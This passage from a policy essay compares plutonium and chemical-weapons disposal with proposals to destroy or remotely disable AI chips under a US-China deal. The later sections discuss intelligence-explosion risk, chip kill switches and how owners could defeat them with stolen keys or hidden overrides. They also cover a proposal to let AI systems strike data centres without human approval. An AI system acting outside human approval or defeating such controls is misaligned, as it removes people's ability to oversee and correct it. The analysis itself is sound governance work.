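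The new plan resembles what the United States promised in 2000, but it would not automatically have satisfied the agreement. For American plutonium, the 2010 text named only conventional light-water reactors and one planned type of gas-cooled reactor, and Russia would have had to approve any other type in writing. The companies want to use the plutonium, or study its use, in a range of advanced designs. Russian inspectors would also have had the right to check the spent fuel, but none will do so now.

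### How much is gone and where the rest is

Apparently, neither country has officially disposed of any plutonium under the agreement. The State Department reported in April 2018 that neither had met the target of starting disposal that year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018). The opinion article in The Moscow Times says that nobody ever began burning weapons-grade plutonium in reactors. Russia's BN-800 reactor runs on MOX fuel, but the plutonium in that fuel seems to come from civilian reactors.

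The United States has buried some plutonium outside the agreement. It diluted about three tonnes of plutonium wastes and buried them in New Mexico before considering the method for its main surplus, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The National Academies report that in 2016 the government decided to dilute six more tonnes that had not come from warhead cores.

The declarations attached to the 2010 text are still the best public guide to where each country's 34 tonnes are, though some of the material has probably moved since. Russia listed 25 tonnes of metal and warhead parts at the Mayak nuclear complex, in a storage building the United States helped build, and nine tonnes of oxide at other sites. The United States listed 25 tonnes of metal and warhead cores at the Pantex plant in Texas and at Savannah River. Its other nine tonnes were spread among those two sites, Los Alamos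 in New Mexico, Hanford in Washington State and the Livermore laboratory in California.

### Grievance or pretext

Russia had a valid complaint. Podvig calls this one of the relatively rare cases in which the United States violated an agreement, and says that its disregard for a binding obligation did a lot of damage. Arbatov, a security scholar in Moscow, agreed that Putin "had a point". The State Department's 2018 report said that neither country had violated the agreement. That is defensible if only disposing of the 34 tonnes by an unapproved method counts as a violation, since the United States had not yet done so. But it had announced that it would, and had not asked for Russia's consent.

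Russia's technical objection was weaker. The American government could dig up the diluted plutonium, which remains weapons-grade, but had no reason to because it already had tens of tonnes of other plutonium. According to Podvig, Rosatom officials would not have called dilution real disposal, but would also have said that Russia did not particularly care what the Americans did with their surplus. ExchangeMonitor reported in 2016 that a Russian expert found dilution acceptable if the United States could show that it was irreversible.

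The timing also suggests that plutonium was not the main issue. Putin suspended the agreement on the day Washington broke off talks with Russia about the war in Syria. Two days later, Russia suspended two other nuclear agreements, citing only the sanctions over Ukraine. Russia had already stopped most cooperation on securing nuclear materials. Arbatov concluded that Moscow could not have expected its conditions to be accepted and wanted to unsettle Washington with a show of confidence.

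IPFM gives more weight to the American change of method, which it says caused the suspension "to a large extent". Dolzikova (2016) calls the Russian accusations "accurate but not entirely fair", which seems right. The change gave Russia a legitimate reason to suspend the agreement, and bad relations explain why it used that reason instead of negotiating. If relations had been better, Russia would probably have approved dilution in return for some inspections, much as the United States had approved Russia's use of fast reactors.

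The cost problem came before either of these. If the American plant had opened on time and on budget, the United States would not have needed Russia's consent. Russia might still have suspended the agreement over Ukraine, as it did the other agreements, but without a legal excuse, and both countries might have burned some plutonium first.

### Agreeing on what counts as irreversible

In a 2000 statement republished by the American Institute of Physics, the two governments promised that disposal would be "transparent and irreversible". The agreement set detailed criteria for the methods it named but no general test for judging a new one. When the United States could no longer afford the method that satisfied both countries, they had no shared standard for judging a replacement.

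An agreement on AI chips could fail in the same way if it named a method, such as blowing fuses, without saying what the method had to achieve. If the fuses turned out to be unreliable and one government switched to firmware limits, its rival could fairly object that the chips' owner might undo those limits in minutes. The two governments would then have to settle the dispute when they trusted each other least.

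Negotiators could instead define the result that a downgrade must achieve. For example, a chip might count as permanently downgraded only if restoring a tenth of its original training speed would take a skilled team at least a year and cost more than a new chip. Each side could give a random sample of its altered chips to the other side's engineers, who would try to restore them. Shredded chips would pass, chips limited by firmware would fail, and chips limited by fuses would pass or fail depending on their design. If the agreement banned new chips, their price would mean little, and the test would have to rely on time alone.

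## Destroying chemical weapons under a deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines destruction by its result, so it avoids the dispute over methods that damaged the plutonium agreement. A state has destroyed a chemical weapon once it has made the munition permanently unusable and converted the chemical, essentially irreversibly, into something unsuitable for weapons. States choose their own methods, but they may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. The United States could therefore change methods halfway through without Russia's consent.

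The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and required members to destroy all their chemical weapons within ten years. Eight members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, confirmed in July 2023 that the last of the declared weapons had been destroyed, 11 years after the extended deadline of 2012 (OPCW, 2023).

### The timetable

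New members had 30 days to declare their weapons. Under the verification rules in FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, they had to give the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site and a detailed inventory, including empty munitions. Inspectors compared the stores with the declarations and kept returning until the stores were empty. Members could remove weapons only to destroy them, and inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were running.

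*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) sets out the deadlines. Members had five years to destroy empty munitions and less dangerous chemicals, and ten years for the most dangerous ones, such as sarin, VX and mustard. They also had to destroy 1% of the most dangerous group within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. These intermediate targets gave early warning of trouble when Russia missed the first one in 2000.

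A member that expected to miss the ten-year deadline could ask for an extension, but not beyond 29 April 2012.

| Country | Declared (tonnes) | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | Not published | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | Not published | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Syria | About 1,300 | Mid-2014 | January 2016 |
| Russia | About 40,000 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
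| Libya | About 1,400 | April 2012 | January 2018 |
| Iraq | Unknown, in bombed bunkers | None fixed | March 2018 |
| United States | About 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 |

Only South Korea and India met their final deadlines. The dates for Syria and Libya cover only the weapons they had declared.

### How the American estimate grew

In the mid-1980s, long before the convention, Congress ordered the destruction of the American stockpile because the weapons were deteriorating, according to the CDC, the national public health agency. GAO's *Chemical Munitions* (1985) gives the Army's early estimate of the cost.

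| Date | Total cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | GAO |
| April 1991 | $6.5 billion, up from $3.1 billion | GAO |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | GAO |
| 1997 | $12.4 billion | GAO |
| 2000 | $14.9 billion | GAO |
| Spending from 1986 to 2022 | $41.7 billion, adjusted for inflation | Arms Control Association |

The estimates do not all cover exactly the same work. The Salt Lake Tribune (2023) puts the programme's overrun at 2,900% by comparing an early projection of $1.4 billion with a final cost of almost $42 billion, without adjusting for decades of inflation. The 1985 estimate would be about $4.6 billion in 2022 dollars, so the real cost was about nine times what the Army had expected. Closing the last plants would take two more years and another $2.5 billion, according to a 2023 Defense Department article published by Joint Base San Antonio.

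### Why destruction took so long

No one had designed the weapons to be taken apart. Many munitions contained explosives as well as poison. Some leaked, and workers had to put those in extra containers and handle them separately. GAO warned in 1995 that old propellant could ignite by itself.

The Army planned to take the munitions apart by machine and burn the chemicals, explosives and metal parts in separate furnaces. Many people living near the storage sites feared toxic smoke. By July 1995 the Army had spent about $2 billion and destroyed 2% of the stockpile. It had built two of nine planned incinerators, and only the one on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific was working. GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) found that the cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and local communities accepted the disposal method, and that getting their agreement had consistently taken longer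 than the Army expected.

In 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to test alternatives to incineration. Colorado and Kentucky, where opposition was strong, eventually got plants that relied mainly on chemical neutralisation. At Pueblo, Colorado, workers drained mustard agent from the shells and mixed it with hot water, and bacteria then broke down the product. The plant neutralised 2,613 tons of mustard agent from more than 780,000 munitions, according to Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023). Workers in Kentucky neutralised nerve agents with sodium hydroxide solution.

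The two sites held only about a tenth of the American stockpile. The United States had destroyed the rest by the end of 2011, and the last tenth took over 11 more years. The dispute over incineration explains much of that delay, but not all of it, because by 1995 the planned completion date had already slipped from 1994 to 2004. A ban on moving the weapons between states also made the work harder, because each site needed its own plant, although the 1985 estimate had allowed for this.

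Russia's main problem was money. Its first large destruction plant, at Gorny, opened in December 2002, eight months after Russia was supposed to have destroyed 20% of its stock. That year the G8 countries promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy dangerous weapons and materials, including chemical weapons. By the end of 2010 Russia had destroyed 49% of its stock.

Smaller programmes ran into accidents and war. Albania's incinerator reportedly burned out. Libya stopped work in February 2011 when a heating unit failed, and could not import parts because of sanctions and a civil war.

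### What happened when the deadline passed

When the United States asked in 2006 to extend its deadline for destroying its chemical weapons to April 2012, it said it did not expect to finish by then. Members could have used the convention's penalties, which include suspending a country's rights and referring a serious case to the United Nations.

Instead, in December 2011, the members voted 101 to one to let Libya, Russia and the United States continue destroying their weapons after the deadline. Each had to submit a plan with a completion date, report on its progress, accept visits and keep paying for the destruction and its inspection. Iran voted against. It called the American delay a clear case of non-compliance, and wanted members to say so formally, report it to the United Nations and set a strict new time limit.

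*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines* describes the decision as an informal version of the procedures in environmental treaties, which help a country return to compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. Its author took part in the final negotiations on the convention and recalls no discussion of such a procedure. The negotiators may have assumed that extensions would be enough.

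Under international law, a serious breach can give other parties grounds to suspend or end a treaty. No member tried to end the convention over the missed deadlines, probably for several reasons:

- Inspectors could see that both large stockpiles were shrinking, and neither owner seemed to want its weapons back.
- Russia and the United States were both late, so neither could easily demand punishment for the other.
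- Ending the convention would have freed the late countries from their duty to destroy the rest.

The United States finished two months before its new target of September 2023, but Russia finished almost two years after its new target of December 2015, and Libya about a year after its new target of December 2016. President Putin criticised the American delay when Russia finished, but Russia stayed in the convention.

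This leniency would be riskier with AI chips. A country gained little from being five years late in destroying nerve gas under inspection, but it could use running chips to train models throughout a delay of the same length. Members of a chip agreement could safely be as patient only if chips past their deadline were switched off.

### Factories that could stay open

The convention also required members to close their chemical weapons factories and destroy them within ten years. A member with a compelling need could instead convert a factory to civilian use if the other members approved. Members declared 97 factories, of which they destroyed 74, including all 27 in Syria, and converted 23, most of them in Russia.

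The conditions for conversion were strict:

- The owner had to remove the specialised equipment.
- The factory could not make or use the chemicals that the convention controls most tightly.
- It could be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other civilian plant of a permitted kind.
- Inspectors kept a right of access for ten years after they certified the conversion.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention originally had to finish converting weapons plants to peaceful use by April 2003. Libya joined only in 2004 and wanted to make medicines at its Rabta plant, so members changed the rule to allow later conversions.

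The comparison with other civilian plants would offer little protection against renewed AI chip production, because even a factory making phone chips could switch back fairly quickly. An agreement would need a fixed standard instead, such as a minimum time that resuming production would have to take.

### The weapons Syria did not declare

Three of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons did not declare all of them at first. Albania joined the convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its weapons until 2003. After the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's new government declared more weapons in November 2011 and February 2012. Syria's omissions were the most serious, because its government went on using chemical weapons.

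Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It shipped its declared chemicals abroad in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites it had used for three attacks in March 2017. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 members suspended several of its rights.

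The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successors have let inspectors search. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria's original declaration was still inaccurate and incomplete in May 2026. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited just over 20. They had resolved seven of the 26 problems they had reported since 2014.

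That month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that these included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that by September, Syria had also found another production plant and a previously unknown chemical for making nerve agents.

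In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. On 23 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency.

Inspectors have to watch destruction to confirm what was destroyed, as a case in Syria shows. In January 2026 they went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said someone had taken them to a local scrapyard and destroyed them, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). If that is true, the cylinders are no longer a danger, but nobody can confirm how many there were or what they had held. A government that scrapped AI chips before inspectors arrived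 would leave the same doubt about how many it had had.

For over a decade, inspectors could tell that Syria's records were inconsistent, but they could not find most of the missing weapons until a new government helped them. An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on a change of government, so a gap in either country's chip records might stay unexplained for as long as the agreement lasted.

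Syria may not be the only country with undeclared weapons. In 2023 an American official said Russia was keeping some and questioned whether China had destroyed all of its stock (The Hill, *US destroys last of its chemical weapons, ending decades-long effort*, 2023). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention (Rozei, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, 2023).

### A storage treaty for most of its life

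The convention required members to destroy their chemical weapons, but for decades its inspectors also guarded against the misuse of weapons still in storage. At the end of 2010, more than 13 years after the convention took effect, Russia still had about 20,000 tonnes and the United States about 5,000, together a third of everything members had declared.

Inspected storage seems to have worked. No country is known to have taken declared weapons out of it for use, and Syria's later attacks used weapons it had hidden or made since. But this is weak evidence that it would work for chips, because the United States and Russia had little use for their old chemical weapons and would want their chips back.

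Negotiators who choose destruction should therefore plan for the storage that comes first. If the chips have to be sealed until they can be scrapped, the seals, inspections and limits on data centres matter from the first day, even if the official timetable is short.

### What would delay the destruction of chips

Chips would be far easier to destroy than chemical weapons. A million H100s and their servers weigh about 16,000 tonnes. One shredder handling five tonnes an hour could destroy them in four and a half months of continuous work, and ten shredders would need two weeks. The state could also bring the chips to one site, since they do not leak or explode.

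The United States spent about $1.5 million per tonne destroying its chemical weapons. Shredding a tonne of H100 servers might cost $1,000, but replacing the 60 or so chips inside would cost about $900,000. Hardly anyone in the United States wanted to keep the chemical weapons, so the dispute was mainly about how to destroy them, whereas chip owners would argue about whether to destroy their property at all.

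Most American AI chips belong to companies, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Lawsuits could last for years, especially over which chips count as surplus and whether owners should be paid the replacement cost or their lost income. Congress might also delay the money, as donors and governments did when Russia was destroying its chemical weapons.

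Owners of surplus chips would profit from delay too. By the earlier estimate of rents, ten million chips would bring in about $10 billion for every month before the shredding began. A government might also wait to see whether its rival destroyed its chips first. Owners of chemical weapons, by contrast, had reason to hurry, since each month of storage cost money and exposed people nearby to the risk of a leak.

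An agreement could remove most of the reward for delay by requiring owners to switch off their surplus chips before arguments about compensation began. It could then require both countries to destroy the same share of their chips each month, and let either pause if the other fell behind. If the process still took years, owners would have less reason to resist as their stored chips lost value.

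## Keeping chips running while a rival can disable them

Chip owners would resist destruction because their chips earn money. In the scenario *AI 2040*, both countries could keep using and building chips, and the newer ones would be destroyed only if the agreement failed. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

### Why new chips should be removable

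Plan A says the deal may break down and warns that a collapse could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and keep speeding up their own improvement. More chips would make the explosion faster. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a deal that stops developers in 2029, when they are a year from superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). If the deal collapsed in 2033, they might be a month away because of the chips built in the meantime.

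According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table applies that estimate to the growth in Plan A.

| Year of collapse | Computing compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
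| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so these figures are guesses. How much the extra speed matters also depends on how dangerous the world already was. Forethought points out that someone who already expects near-certain disaster loses little if it comes sooner. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the build-up could cause one.

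Plan A proposes that if the deal ends, the chips built after it began should be destroyed, leaving each country with roughly what it had at the start. According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, concludes that building more data centres is a good idea only if fast growth has large benefits and both verification and destruction are reliable.

### Codes from a rival

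Kokotajlo describes two ways to ensure that new chips can be taken out of use, and recommends using both. In one, American chips keep working only if China regularly sends them a code, and Chinese chips need a code from the United States.

Digital signatures are a plausible way to let a rival disable chips. The rival holds a secret key, and the manufacturer builds a matching public key into every chip. The rival signs a message that allows a particular chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature and stops when it has used up its allowance, unless a new message has arrived. Counting operations is safer than setting an expiry date, because an owner could tamper with the chip's clock.

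A chip without a code is locked but intact, and its owner's engineers can keep trying to break the lock for as long as they like. Withholding codes is therefore more like sealing chips in their racks than destroying them. A chip could be designed to blow its own fuses after a month without a code, but then a long breakdown in communications would ruin an honest owner's chips.

### Data centres within a rival's reach

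The other method does not require trusting electronics. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. *AI 2040* chose these hosts because Mongolia is poorly protected against China's army, and Canada against the American army. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep the United States from getting them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

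Kokotajlo suggests putting the data centres abroad because many American ones are in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, where a Chinese missile strike could start a world war. Seizing a building in Mongolia might not start one, but it would still be a military confrontation between nuclear powers, and Kokotajlo accepts that it could escalate.

The hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy. They would also gain power over both rivals, since they too could seize or destroy the chips on their soil. Kokotajlo thinks this would attract volunteers, and would accept other hosts if Canada or Mongolia refused. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient locations, when they have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees.

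Electricity is another obstacle. One reader put Mongolia's power capacity at about 2 gigawatts, while ten million H100s would need about 14. The AI Futures Project replied that builders would put up new power stations alongside the data centres. That is possible, but it would add years to the project and make it more expensive.

### What the threat depends on

The threat of destruction can hold an agreement together only if four things are true:

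1. The rival can disable the chips before a violation does its harm.
2. The owner cannot secretly remove the switch.
3. Nobody triggers the switch by accident or for advantage.
4. The rival will use it when necessary, even though it will probably lose its own chips in return.

**Disabling the chips in time.** A violator would start just after receiving new codes, so if each code lasted a day, it would have a day of computing before its chips stopped. That day would cover about a fifteenth of the explosion in the table in 2033, but all of it in 2040. Hourly codes would leave the violator much less time, but an hour's break in communications would then stop a large part of the economy.

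Forethought thinks even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be fatal. A violator could also copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing the data centres, and so start the next race ahead. Kokotajlo proposes that frontier developers publish logs of their research as it happens, so that rival companies and governments could spot anything alarming at once. This would be faster than monthly audits, but it would work only for research that appears in the logs.

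Seizing a data centre abroad also takes time, and the owner could fly in troops to defend it. Forethought therefore suggests keeping the owner's forces out of the host country and the surrounding area. A third power would make the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach, the United States would have to rely on China to help stop a European violation. China and Europe could also break the deal together, and the United States could not stop them alone.

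The owner might disable the rival's off switch, since it has the chips, the engineers and years to work on them. It could find a flaw in the chip, steal the rival's secret key and sign its own codes, or have its manufacturer build in a hidden override. Kokotajlo concedes that a government might suspect such tricks, and suggests siting the chips abroad, which is harder to cheat on.

Inspectors could find broken switches by withholding codes from a random sample of chips, much as they would test for fake ones. But an override that the owner planned to activate only in a crisis would pass these tests. To find one, inspectors would have to study the chip's design and check that the factory had followed it.

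Nvidia, which would have to build the switches into most American chips, has publicly opposed them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. The security concern has some force, since anyone who blocked the codes could shut down a country's AI. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because customers would pay less for chips that a foreign government could stop. Both governments could still require the switches under a treaty.

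*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, gives several reasons why a government might use the switch even if no violation had occurred. China might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's and that it would gain if both sides lost them. An unstable president might act on impulse. An honest government could also use it by mistake, because no sign as clear as missiles on radar would show that a dangerous project had begun, and experts would probably disagree about whether a new training method was dangerous.

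If each government had even a 1% chance per year of wrongly stopping the other's chips, the chance of at least one such shutdown within ten years would be 18%.

The critique also faults the deal for having no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the work and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even its loose version would be better than no deal.

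Kokotajlo argues that a government will not abuse its power to destroy a rival's chips, for example over a tariff, if it expects to lose its own. This seems right for ordinary disputes, but the deterrent does not help with false alarms, when a government sincerely believes it is in danger.

The heavy losses that discourage a government from disabling a rival's chips without cause also make its threat to punish violations harder to believe. Forethought considers this the plan's most serious weakness. Under nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because its rival would strike back. Likewise, a government would be reluctant to destroy a violator's data centres, because the violator would then destroy that government's data centres.

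Suppose a government sees a violation and believes that destroying the chips would prevent any resulting disaster. It should act if

*q* × *D* > *C*

where *q* is the probability that the violation would lead to disaster, *D* is the harm from that disaster, and *C* is what the government's own country would lose in the exchange. With harm of $100 trillion and losses of $5 trillion, the government should act if it thinks disaster at least 5% likely. If its economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the losses reached $50 trillion, it should act only if disaster was at least 50% likely. The harm might grow with the economy too, in which case the threshold would rise less. Even so, the growth that Plan A allows could weaken the threat at the same time as it made a collapse more dangerous.

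A violator that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so Plan A would let the rival disable those as well as data centres. Forethought estimates that carrying out the threat would then destroy most of the physical economy. It cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a smaller example of the pressure that any government considering it would face.

China would have another reason to hesitate before using the switch. By 2040 in the scenario, it has more than half as much computing as the United States. If both countries lost their active chips, only those in cold storage would remain, and China would have a tenth as much as the United States. Using the switch would therefore worsen China's position in a race with the United States, though a Chinese leader who feared that any superintelligence would be catastrophic might use it anyway.

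Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down. In one example, American companies make real progress on safety and announce plans to build superintelligence. Other countries have doubts, but not strong enough to justify wrecking their own economies, so they let it happen. He argues this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare, and governments that were truly terrified would have acted. The argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

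Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and the response faster, but a false alarm would then trigger an attack that nobody could stop.

A better remedy might be to let the rival shut down one data centre at a time. Stopping a single suspicious project for a week would do little damage, so a government would be more willing to do it, and it could restore the codes after a mistake. But governments might then start using shutdowns to win trade disputes, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid. Negotiators could limit this by requiring a country to pay compensation if it stopped a project without good evidence.

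### Sabotage without consent

A year before Plan A, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a related form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls Plan A's arrangement a version of MAIM. Hendrycks complained publicly that Plan A had not credited the idea, and the AI Futures Project called this an oversight and promised to add a citation.

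The main difference is that Plan A depends on consent, with each country deliberately making its chips easy for the other to destroy. MAIM needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. MAIM may be easier to carry out in one respect, because a state can sabotage a single project in secret and might keep its own data centres. But the state has to find the project and get past the project's defences, and a strike would usually hit the rival's own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres away from cities and a clear ladder of escalation, so that an attack on a data centre is less likely to lead to war.

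The MIRI draft also has a last resort of this kind. If there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence, members may act to stop it. Except in emergencies, they must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by force. Members could do this without giving up their own chips, but they might have to attack a nuclear-armed state on its own territory. Plan A is meant to settle in advance where such an attack would happen and what it would destroy.

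### What the option keeps and gives up

If a rival can switch chips off, the chips can keep earning money and remain available for safety research, and owners would not need compensation for scrapped property. But this gives the two countries less certainty than destroying the chips, which no future government could reverse. Chips left running are safe only if the switch works and someone is willing to use it.

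The option also does little about today's surplus. Existing chips were not built with these switches, and Plan A aims to remove only what the countries add after the deal. Returning to the present stock would not reassure someone who thinks it is already large enough for a catastrophe. Governments could fit existing chips with extra security processors, or move the chips to data centres abroad once those are built.

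One reader of Plan A asked the AI Futures Project why governments willing to go this far would not instead destroy a large share of existing chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips might overtake the rest of the world after other chips had been destroyed. Under Plan A, such a project could not keep up with the open projects.
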